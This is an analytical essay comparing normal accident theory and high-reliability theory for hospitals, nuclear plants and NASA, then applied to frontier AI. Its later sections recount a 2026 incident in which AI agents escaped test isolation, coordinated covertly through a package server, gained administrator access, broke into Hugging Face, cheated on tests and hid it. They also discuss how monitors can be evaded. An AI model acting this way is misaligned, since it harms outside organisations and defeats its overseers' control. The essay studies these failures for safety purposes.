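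The part about complexity is convincing. Operators who knew how the pressurizer could mislead them would have had a much better chance at Three Mile Island. The argument about coupling works only where the process can be paused safely. A carrier can send its planes to land elsewhere while sailors look for a lost tool. A reactor has no equivalent, because its core stays hot after a shutdown. At Three Mile Island, only a different design could have given the operators more time.

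### Two nurses and one dose

The schools can also disagree about a single safety measure. *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2006), by Michal Tamuz and Michael Harrison, compares the schools and discusses practices such as double-checking medication. Before a patient gets a dangerous drug, a second nurse or a pharmacist confirms the drug and the dose.

From the high-reliability point of view, a second nurse's check is sensible redundancy, much like the buddy system on the carriers, because the second person can catch the first one's mistakes. Normal accident theory gives reasons for doubt, since another check adds a step to an already complicated process and can blur responsibility. The first nurse may take less care because someone else will look, and the second may only glance at the label, assuming that a trusted colleague got it right.

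Suppose nurses prepare 10,000 doses and get 100 wrong. The number of errors that reach patients depends on how many a second nurse catches and on whether the first nurse becomes less careful.

| Situation | Wrong doses prepared | Share the second nurse catches | Wrong doses that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 100 | None | 100 |
| Careful second check | 100 | 90 percent | 10 |
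| Hurried second check | 100 | 30 percent | 70 |
| Hurried check, and a less careful first nurse | 150 | 30 percent | 105 |

In the last case, the hospital would be slightly better off without the check, and it would also save the second nurse's time. But this requires both a poor check and a careless first nurse. If the second nurse catches 90 percent of the errors, the first would have to make ten times as many before the benefit disappeared. If the second nurse catches only 30 percent, the benefit disappears once the first makes about 43 percent more errors.

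The theories disagree here about something a hospital can measure. It can have a pharmacist recheck a sample of doses after both nurses have finished, and compare the errors that got through with the ones the second nurse caught. If the second nurse misses most errors, the hospital can have that nurse work out the dose from the doctor's order before seeing the first nurse's answer. It can also limit double-checks to the most dangerous drugs, so nurses have time to do them properly.

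A follower of Perrow would try to make the error impossible. Concentrated potassium chloride, for instance, can stop a patient's heart if a nurse injects it undiluted by mistake. Many hospitals have removed the vials from ordinary wards and supply pre-diluted bags instead. A nurse there can still pick up the wrong bag, but can no longer inject the concentrate by mistake, even when the staff are tired.

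## Do high-reliability practices work, and under what conditions?

Organizations that deliberately adopted high-reliability practices have had mixed results. American hospitals got their staff to report more problems, but the largest comparison found no difference in serious harm. American nuclear plants improved a great deal after Three Mile Island, although so much changed at once that it's hard to say how much the practices contributed. Members of the Berkeley group thought that high reliability depended on fairly rare conditions, including a technology that people already understand well.

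### Hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American veterans, has made the biggest attempt to adopt high-reliability practices. It began with a pilot at its Truman medical center from 2016 to 2018. Staff practiced teamwork and learned to trace the causes of accidents, senior managers walked around the hospital every day, and the hospital held a safety forum every month.

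According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), Truman's staff reported more low-harm events, and their survey answers about safety ended up better than those at the VHA as a whole. Morales and colleagues found that reports rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients. Better-led units tend to report more of their errors, so the increase probably reflects staff openness, but it isn't evidence that patients were safer. The rate of serious events didn't change relative to the rest of the VHA.

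The pilot's most encouraging result is that deaths and complications fell relative to the rest of the VHA. The timing is slightly odd, though, because the improvement came immediately, and new habits ought to take months to spread through a hospital. Since the pilot included only one hospital, anything else that changed there in 2016 could explain the improvement.

The VHA then started the program at 18 facilities in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 67 in 2021. *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared the first 18 with all the others. Survey scores for openness about errors rose by 4.95 points at the first 18 and by 3.25 elsewhere. Teamwork scores rose by 4.87 and 4.41 points, a gap too small to matter much. The first 18 also reported more close calls, but had no significant advantage in serious events.

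This was a better test than the pilot, but still not a very good one. The other 121 facilities started the same program a year or two after the first 18, so by the end no untreated group was left. Covid also disrupted all of them midway through the study.

A network of American children's hospitals had better results. Lyren and colleagues (2017), whose study Morales and colleagues summarize, followed 32 hospitals as they trained their staff in high-reliability principles. Serious events fell by about a third, and eight of nine common kinds of hospital-acquired harm became less frequent. But the study had no control group, and the hospitals were also working together to prevent those particular harms, so the principles may account for only part of the improvement.

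Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, asked whether the hospitals in this network that had adopted more of the practices harmed fewer patients. Hospitals' overall adoption scores were not significantly related to serious harm. Hospitals with a better safety culture had less serious harm, but safety culture was the one component that stood out among several tested. People may also think better of their hospital's culture when less has gone wrong there. The researchers invited 95 hospitals and could use answers from only 25.

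Staff may not have become safer either. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* covers 124 VHA facilities and reports no significant link between the program and injuries to staff who lift and move patients.

| Hospitals | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truman, 2016–2018 | One hospital against the whole VHA | Serious events unchanged; deaths and complications improved |
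| 139 VHA facilities, 2019–2023 | The first 18 against 121 that started later | No significant difference in serious events |
| 124 VHA facilities | Facilities that had adopted more or less of the program | No significant link with staff injuries from moving patients |
| 32 children's hospitals, 2012–2015 | The same hospitals over time, with no control group | Serious events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days |
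| 25 children's hospitals | Hospitals that had adopted more or less of the practices | No significant link with overall adoption; less harm where safety culture was better |

Serious events are so rare that a study can easily miss a real improvement. At the children's hospitals' starting rate, a hospital with about 270 patients on an average day would have seven or eight serious events a year. Preventing a third of them would leave about five, and a change that size can easily happen by chance from one year to the next. So Truman's unchanged rate means very little. The lack of a difference across 139 VHA facilities is harder to dismiss.

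Myers and Sutcliffe, in *High reliability organising in healthcare*, argue that most hospitals have tried the practices only superficially. Sutcliffe helped formulate the five principles and so has an interest in this explanation, but their examples are good. Hospitals often teach people the vocabulary in a class without changing how they work, and different professions get different parts of the training. At a Canadian hospital studied by Rotteau and colleagues, staff saw more progress in noticing problems than in letting whoever knows most decide. One rejected a principle outright, saying, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify." In the sixth year of the VHA's program, *Frontline supervisor perspectives* still called for more resources and more sustained attention from leaders to put the principles into practice.

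Myers and Sutcliffe may be right, but a supporter of the theory could blame shallow adoption for any disappointing result. If shallow adoption were the whole problem, the children's hospitals that had adopted the practices most fully should have done noticeably better than the rest. Randall and colleagues didn't find that, although 25 hospitals are too few to settle the question.

Hospitals have good reason to encourage reporting, because they can't fix problems they don't hear about. But the evidence doesn't yet justify telling patients that a hospital with a high-reliability program is less likely to do them serious harm.

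### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It keeps its grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies have a strong reason to accept this, because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them, a situation Joseph Rees describes in his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

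In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO tracked these shutdowns and pressed companies to reduce them, so it probably deserves some of the credit.

It is difficult to say how much INPO contributed, because every American nuclear operator belonged to it, leaving none for comparison. The NRC also demanded better training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. Many of the plants were new in 1980, and their staff gradually found the faults and gained experience. Later, some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. Several plants with poor records also closed, which raised the average performance of the rest. Other countries aren't much help as a comparison after 1989, when the world's nuclear operators set up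 a similar association in response to Chernobyl.

Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. Leveson and colleagues criticize both accident schools for confusing reliability with safety, and judging a plant's safety by its shutdowns is a good example of that confusion. An automatic shutdown interrupts the electricity supply, so it counts as unreliable, but it often means the safety system worked. A company can have fewer shutdowns because it repaired its equipment, which makes the plant safer, or because it learned to keep running with a problem, which doesn't.

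The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, did the second of these. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure in. The acid had been leaking for years while the plant kept running. The NRC had wanted the reactor closed for inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February. Neither the NRC nor INPO's reviewers had found the hole.

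The fall in shutdowns is still good evidence that the plants were better run. Each sudden shutdown puts demands on equipment and operators, as the Three Mile Island accident showed, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer opportunities for a worse accident. The fall is weaker evidence about the risk of disaster, because a disaster can begin with something that doesn't trip any alarm.

### NASA after *Columbia*

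The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) judged NASA against traits drawn from both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory, though it thought neither theory was "entirely appropriate" for understanding the disaster.

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but its managers behaved quite differently during *Columbia*'s flight. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how engineers worried about the foam strike asked for satellite images of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused without adequate data. The board found that the team studying the strike was well led and had the right experts, but had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. Like the carriers, NASA had people who could improvise, but in this case its managers didn't defer to them.

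The board drew on high-reliability theory for the culture it wanted NASA to have, including a belief that people can prevent serious accidents. It worried that managers who thought accidents were inevitable would accept risks they could have removed. It also adopted Perrow's warning that extra safeguards can themselves cause failures.

The board considered grounding the shuttle permanently, which would have been closer to Perrow's advice, but rejected this because it wanted human space exploration to continue. It doubted that new procedures and better management would be enough. Its main organizational remedy was an independent authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. It also urged the country to replace the shuttle as soon as possible, so it was recommending better management only until the shuttle could be retired.

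One of its models was the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which keeps technical decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders ask for dissenting opinions. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* disaster. NASA didn't use its own past accidents to train new engineers in this way.

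The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happened once every 1,800 reactor-years on average, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. This is much better evidence than the few dozen reactor-years that large commercial plants had accumulated by 1979. But the record doesn't separate the effects of good management from those of good engineering, because the same program also designs the reactors. The board gave the design part of the credit.

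The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The failure rate was 2.9 percent for launches with these checks and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The checks may well have helped, but the two groups may also have had different rockets and budgets.

Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, objected that the board had misread the research. Schulman belonged to the original Berkeley group, so his reading of it carries some weight. The two concluded that NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been a high-reliability organization and couldn't become one. They suggested judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

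The board's report supports this objection. It partly blamed the accident on people who had treated the shuttle as an established vehicle when it was still under development. If NASA was still developing the shuttle, it was strange to compare NASA with organizations that had mastered their technology. But the board's main remedy, giving someone outside the shuttle program the power to stop a launch, didn't depend on that comparison, because such a check would have been useful at any kind of organization.

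The shuttle returned to space in July 2005. Its fuel tank lost another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying for about a year. It then kept the shuttle in service until 2011 without losing another crew. That record is weak evidence of success because there were only 22 flights after *Columbia*. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and even if the risk had stayed the same, there was about a two-thirds chance that the next 22 would all return safely.

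### What the researchers thought was necessary

Todd La Porte's chapter for NASA, *Institutional Issues for Continued Space Exploration* (2006), draws on his 1996 article "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and at Risk" to set out what such an organization needs from its own people and from outsiders. La Porte was more willing than Boin and Schulman to treat these needs as goals NASA could work toward, but he called them "a formidable array of conditions" for any organization, even in the short term.

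One condition for high-reliability practices is a technology that people understand, and this condition best explains the objection about NASA. Schulman (2021) writes that high-reliability organizations provide the same service repeatedly and so gain long experience with their equipment. Power grid operators, for example, know that they can bring more generators online or reroute electricity, and they know roughly what each action will do. This lets them agree on what counts as a mistake. A research laboratory, by contrast, expects many of its attempts to fail, and people will call it a success if one eventually works.

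The organization and the public also have to agree on which events must never happen. Nobody disputes that controllers should prevent airliners from colliding, or that a water company shouldn't poison a city, and everyone would know at once if they had failed. Schulman thinks this changes how managers treat probabilities. Two once-a-century floods can come in successive years through bad luck, without proving the forecast wrong. Managers who have promised that an event will never happen can't blame bad luck if it does, so they prepare for it even when it seems very unlikely.

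Schulman contrasts this with Covid. Health officials could not prevent every death, and nobody had agreed on how many would count as a failure. Before the pandemic, Americans had tolerated between 12,000 and 61,000 flu deaths a year. The virus was also new, so officials had to choose treatments and rules before they knew how well these would work. He doubts that "reliability" had a clear meaning in that situation.

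Hospitals fall in between. They can agree never to operate on the wrong patient, but many patients die despite excellent care, and it's often unclear whether a different decision would have saved them. Schulman also notes that even real high-reliability organizations handle slips and falls much as other employers do, because their special effort goes into preventing catastrophes. This may be one reason the VHA's program had no clear effect on staff injuries.

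High-reliability practices are expensive. La Porte's organizations trained people for several jobs, kept spare capacity for surprises, and sometimes had separate groups compete to find the same faults. They could afford this partly because the public dreaded the accidents they were trying to prevent. Schulman says this dread gave them steady political support for safety spending, whereas attention to most other accidents fades. A company would find such spending difficult to sustain if its competitors spent less on safety and its customers couldn't tell the difference.

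La Porte also thought these organizations would struggle to keep their safety culture without pressure from outside. He called those who apply this pressure "watchers", among them regulators, legislators, customers, citizens' groups and industry bodies such as INPO. The watchers need current, reliable information and a way to impose consequences. The NRC, for example, kept two or three inspectors at each nuclear plant who had access to nearly all the plant's information and meetings. On the Navy's nuclear carriers, officers responsible for the reactors reported problems to an office in Washington as well as to the captain.

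The need for watchers partly answers Perrow's complaint about executives, because La Porte didn't assume executives would do the right thing if left alone. But the need for watchers also means that good habits inside a company can't fully replace regulation. If a regulator is weak or depends on the company for information, one of the conditions is missing, however careful the staff are.

The conditions may not all be necessary. La Porte warned that the findings came mainly from three types of organizations, and that nobody knew how many others might qualify. The Berkeley group studied only successful organizations, so it can't know whether one with less money or a newer technology would have failed. The same problem affects the evidence for the practices. Someone who cites the carriers as evidence for letting experts decide is relying on crews that also had a familiar technology, generous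 funding and close supervision.

The conditions don't cover every kind of harm either. Schulman points out that nuclear plant managers haven't focused on where their used fuel will end up, and that airlines can operate very safely while contributing to climate change. People in these organizations may worry about such harms, but they don't manage them as carefully as the risk of an immediate accident.

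### Stopping outside analysis

High-reliability organizations, as Schulman describes them, stop when they encounter conditions they haven't analyzed. In a nuclear plant, the statement "we're operating outside of analysis" can be enough to shut down the reactor. Air traffic controllers can close a block of airspace when they no longer know what to expect there, and pilots can refuse to take off if they aren't sure of the weather or the plane. None of these decisions requires proof that an accident is coming.

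They also try to act earlier. Engineers work backward from each forbidden event to the mistakes that could cause it, and then to the conditions in which people tend to make those mistakes. These conditions may be physical, such as a missing backup or a temperature that is too high, or they may concern people, such as a noisy control room, an overloaded operator or two departments that no longer trust each other. If the staff can't correct the problem quickly, they may stop work.

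This policy causes many unnecessary stops, which the organizations accept. Suppose operators meet 100 unfamiliar situations over several years, one of which would end in a $10 billion disaster if they didn't stop. Stopping all 100 times at $1 million each would cost $100 million, an excellent bargain for society even though 99 of the stops achieved nothing. It may be a bad bargain for the company, which wouldn't pay for the whole disaster if it would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion. A manager whose bonus depends on output might also have left the job before the disaster happens. This is one reason the policy needs regulators who will support a stop.

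Operators also have to notice when they've left the conditions they know. Those at Three Mile Island thought they were dealing with a familiar problem, so a rule about unfamiliar conditions wouldn't have helped them until they realized their readings didn't make sense. Schulman's remedy is to keep asking which assumptions might be wrong and whether someone else has the missing information. That would have been useful at Three Mile Island, since engineers elsewhere had the information the operators lacked.

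Stopping must also be safer than continuing. Controllers can keep new planes out of a block of airspace, but they still have to guide the ones already inside, and shutting down part of a power grid may leave hospitals without electricity. Before an organization begins operating, it therefore has to work out how it will stop.

Under Schulman's rule, NASA would hardly have flown the shuttle, a technology that people didn't yet understand. In *Changing NASA*, a chapter in the same NASA volume as La Porte's, Vaughan writes that the shuttle's design specifications didn't allow foam to damage it, so the rule would have required NASA to stop after the first flight until it understood the foam strikes. Every flight brought surprises, and NASA would have had to stop for all of them. That is a strong reason to agree with Boin and Schulman that NASA couldn't have been a high-reliability organization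 while it flew the shuttle.

An organization that lacks the conditions can't cite the safety of aircraft carriers or air traffic control as a reason to expect the same from itself. Dulac and colleagues likewise think that high-reliability theory's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. An organization without the conditions won't necessarily have a disaster, but to justify proceeding it needs some argument other than high-reliability theory that its work is safe enough.

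Every technology is new at first, so a society that ran only what it fully understood would have no airlines. Airlines could learn from their crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. Where the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, operators have to learn from small tests instead, as biologists did with recombinant DNA, and expand only as far as the results justify. The Navy took a similar approach after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, limiting how deep its submarines could dive and how they could maneuver until each one had passed a new, independent certification.

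## Is frontier AI the kind of technology the two schools had in mind?

Frontier AI matches half of Perrow's description of a system prone to normal accidents. Its parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees, but it isn't tightly coupled. In the best-documented accident so far, at OpenAI in 2026, people had weeks to stop the trouble before it spread. The AI also kept searching for ways around the barriers, a problem neither school had to deal with. Frontier AI developers meet few of the conditions for high reliability.

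Two papers from 2018 were the first to apply the schools to AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organization. In *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*, Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, drew on Perrow to warn that complex, opaque AI systems would have normal accidents. Both wrote mainly about organizations that use AI, whereas the OpenAI accident happened at a company building it.

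### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its agents on isolated virtual computers. Some of the tests measure how well a model can break into software, and OpenAI ran these without the safeguards that protect its public products, to see the models' full abilities. Between May and July 2026, agents escaped this isolation, exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up.

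The Hugging Face incident began when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents training tasks that needed files they couldn't reach. One agent left a note asking for a missing file on an internal server that supplied software packages. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents came to use the server as a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published with it.

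| Dates | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Started the message board and reached the internet | One team saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package server | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a test and identified the message board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
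| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff took it offline, closed the gaps they knew about and wiped the board as a side effect; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Built a new board, got back online and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 16–17 | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
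| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test, connect the two incidents and announce its part |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored material in an account on another company's service and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Scientific American noted that the known damage was limited, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site.

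### Hidden connections

The package server was the kind of component Perrow had in mind. Much like the coffee maker in the airliner over Iowa, it was an ordinary piece of equipment that connected things its owners thought of as separate. Hundreds of test runs could look independent and still affect one another because they all used the same server.

Training was another connection. In the weeks when the first message board was up, OpenAI trained the model that was mainly responsible for the break-in. During one of the training runs behind that model, attempts to probe the surrounding computers became more common, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. If so, wiping the server removed the messages but not what the model had learned, whereas replacing a stuck valve in a reactor removes the fault.

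The test also mattered. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board in July. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but some kept working for days because a published description of the test suggested that the answer alone wouldn't earn a pass. OpenAI's version had no check beyond the answer, so the extra work didn't raise their scores.

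According to the technical report, the cause was "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Perrow described normal accidents as starting in much the same way, and the complexity of AI development fits his theory well.

### Time to intervene

Frontier AI fits normal accident theory much less well on tight coupling. At a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, an accident can develop within minutes. At OpenAI, sixty days passed between the first note on the message board and the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, and staff could have halted the tests on any of those days without endangering anybody.

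Events moved faster toward the end. The agents found usable Hugging Face passwords on July 10 and were running code on the company's servers the next day. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had by then studied what to look for. A day is a lot of warning for a reactor, but much less for a company in which an alarm has to pass through several teams. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 2025 exercises in which a simulated AI company lost control of a system, and monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

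Stopping everything also took longer than staff first reported. By July 23 they had said all work with this family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

AI research is, for now, complex and fairly loosely coupled. Perrow thought people could manage such systems, but the extra time that loose coupling gives them to respond only helps if somebody is watching. Coupling may well tighten once an AI model is widely used. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026). If hospitals and banks come to depend on one company's agents, switching them off could itself do serious harm.

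### A normal accident, an executive failure, or neither?

By Perrow's definition, this was not a normal accident. Several failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, but people had time to stop them, and some of those people had seen the trouble. The responders in late June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the server failure eight days later didn't. Babcock & Wilcox had the same problem before Three Mile Island. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) retells the UN panel's findings and states that engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until a July audit. That is slightly generous to OpenAI, given what its own responders had worked out in June.

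Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the case for executive failure in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, so the accident should not be treated as a mystery about machines. In their view, an agent will take harmful shortcuts if it has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules. They want the law to hold companies liable, as it does for other corporate misconduct.

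A fair amount of evidence supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives one part of it in its title. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but hadn't extended that monitoring to the tests in question, where it had deliberately removed other safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that the company learned of the breach about a week late.

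But Perrow accused leaders of understanding a danger and going ahead anyway, and nothing published so far shows that this happened here. On-call staff made the decision in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July failure didn't know the most important fact. The evidence is also too limited to clear anyone. The main outside inquiry is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they studied the agents' behavior, not the company's management. OpenAI is reviewing its own handling of the warnings.

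Vaughan's account of NASA seems to fit better than Perrow's account of executives. AI researchers are used to models cheating on tests, which they call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes combating it as a constant effort. People who see cheating every day have some reason to treat another odd case as routine, as NASA's engineers did with foam. In July, OpenAI's staff treated the server's failure as a security fault, fixed the holes they could find, and restarted the tests within two days. This explanation is a guess, though. Vaughan needed years in the archives to establish what NASA's managers had believed, and nobody has done comparable research at OpenAI.

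These explanations mostly leave out the agents' behavior, which was part of the cause. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems. It paused until another agent posted "GO" on the board, then took that as authorization. Other agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to join in.

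Tucker and colleagues warn against reading such text as evidence of intentions, because a model produces whatever words are plausible in context. They're right that a line of generated text doesn't prove intent, but an agent can defeat a barrier whether or not it intends anything. For safety, the important difference between an agent and a faulty valve is that the agent searches for ways past the barrier.

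Multiple barriers protect less well against an agent searching for a way through than against random faults. Suppose a system has three independent barriers and each fails on 1 try in 100. A random fault gets past all three about once in a million tries. An agent that can keep each success and continue from there needs, on average, only 100 tries at each barrier, or 300 in all. Agents that share their discoveries on a message board can do roughly the same.

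Similar incidents give reason to doubt that the accident was as rare as OpenAI suggests. On July 19 a second unreleased model, in a separate test, regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a search of about 141,000 test transcripts at Anthropic, a rival developer, found four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Perrow's engineers couldn't foresee which small failures would combine by chance, whereas the agents at OpenAI were looking for a combination that worked. It therefore seems best to call the accident a new kind of organizational failure, in which the technology itself found the gaps that management had left.

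### The conditions for high reliability

The hardest condition for AI developers to meet is the one NASA failed, that people already understand the technology. Anthropic has one of the leading groups working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey announced that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic was already building monitors that used this method, but the team didn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

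*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, compares AI companies directly with industry. Its author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, where engineers usually had years or decades of failure records and detailed models of what causes what. AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do. The author also writes that mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee the required level of safety. That resembles Schulman's rule about stopping when operations go outside analysis, though the author admits in a footnote that companies will try almost anything, including motivated reasoning, to avoid a shutdown. MIRI campaigns against building AI smarter than people, so it has a side in this argument, but the point about records holds regardless of that.

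Developers don't need a complete theory, however. Grid operators need to know what will happen when they bring a generator online, but they don't need to know everything about the generator. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. This is the kind of operational knowledge Schulman describes, but OpenAI acquired it only in August, after the accident.

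The second condition is agreement on what must never happen, and a way of telling at once when it has. Everyone agrees that an AI company's agents shouldn't break into another company, and OpenAI itself has said this incident should never have occurred. But the test rewarded breaking into software, so forbidden behavior and good performance looked much alike until somebody checked whose computer was involved. The failure also wasn't immediately obvious, as a collision between two airliners is to controllers. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it didn't realize that its own agents had broken into the company.

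High-reliability organizations also have money for safety and outsiders who make them spend it. OpenAI has the money. After the accident it interrupted training on the models it planned to release, moved staff to security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But it faces weaker outside pressure than the reactors La Porte described, whose inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close the plant. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an independent evaluator can inspect and warn but can't stop anything, and that the heads of the leading companies say none of them can slow down alone.

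AI developers do best on the last condition, that stopping must be safer than continuing. Halting an experiment loses time and money, but it doesn't endanger anyone the way shutting down an aircraft in flight would. This makes the June decision harder to excuse and the remedy easier to adopt. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

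### Where the comparison breaks down

The Berkeley researchers studied people who provided the same service every day. An AI company does this too when it runs a chatbot for the public, and high-reliability practice has a reasonable chance of working there. The company also builds systems that nobody has run before and finds out what they can do. This often means removing protections on purpose, which is dangerous in any industry. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test after the operators had disabled some of its safety systems for the test. The 2026 accident happened during research, and a company's good record with its public products is little evidence that its research is safe.

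Models are also easy to copy. A model is a file that can run in many places, so shutting down one copy does not remove the others, as OpenAI learned when it found the extra version on July 29. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people estimate freely downloadable models are only three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Users can sometimes remove their guardrails, and a developer can hardly recall a model after releasing it. Even a perfectly run company can therefore protect the public only from its own copies, which makes careful management less effective than it was for the Navy's reactors, which could not be downloaded.

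One large advantage of copying is that OpenAI could turn the accident into a repeatable test, run it with different safeguards, and count how often the models misbehaved. Nuclear engineers could not repeat the meltdown at Three Mile Island Unit 2 to see which instrument would have helped. AI developers who run such tests should learn much faster from each failure than nuclear engineers did.

AI companies also have less time to learn, because each model is soon out of date. The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years were a useful guide to future safety because next year's reactors would be much like last year's. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation around its agents, and then more capable models got through it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If building takes four months and a thorough check takes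 six, the company is always relying on a safety record from an earlier model. AI that helps to build its successors would shorten the building time, but not necessarily the checking time.

The last difference is the most serious for both schools. Operators can misread a reactor, but the reactor doesn't adapt to a new gauge in order to deceive them, as an AI agent might. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asks whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel notes that in the events of 2026, agents had already cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

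MIRI explains the problem with a distinction from reliability engineering between evident and hidden failures. A flat tire is evident because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare stays hidden until someone needs it. Developers can test whether a model deceives them and then train it until it passes. But that training may teach the model to recognize the test, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

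Perrow would see this as another reason to distrust added safeguards. It may be a bigger problem for the high-reliability school, whose methods all depend on learning about small failures early. Rewarding people who report mistakes, as the carriers did, doesn't help much if the system that failed is also hiding the failure.

AI developers aren't in that position yet, at least judging by this case. The agents described frankly in writing what they were doing, and investigators could later read the reasoning behind individual steps. The operators at Three Mile Island knew far less about their own core. But OpenAI had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning while the tests ran, and developers can't assume that future models will be as frank.

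## Would either school pause or restrict frontier AI?

Both schools give reasons to restrict the most capable AI. Perrow's method would leave most of today's models in use. But it would probably class superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, as a technology to abandon until someone can show that it's safe. The high-reliability school's rule about stopping in unfamiliar conditions supports pausing the training of more capable models until developers understand the ones they have. Neither argument offers an easy solution if rivals carry on.

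### Frontier AI on Perrow's chart

Perrow died in 2019, so others have to place frontier AI on his two axes, catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. A reactor's catastrophic potential stays much the same throughout its life, but frontier AI's keeps rising because each generation of models can do more than the last. The 2026 accident at OpenAI did little lasting damage, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that more capable agents that behave just as badly could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

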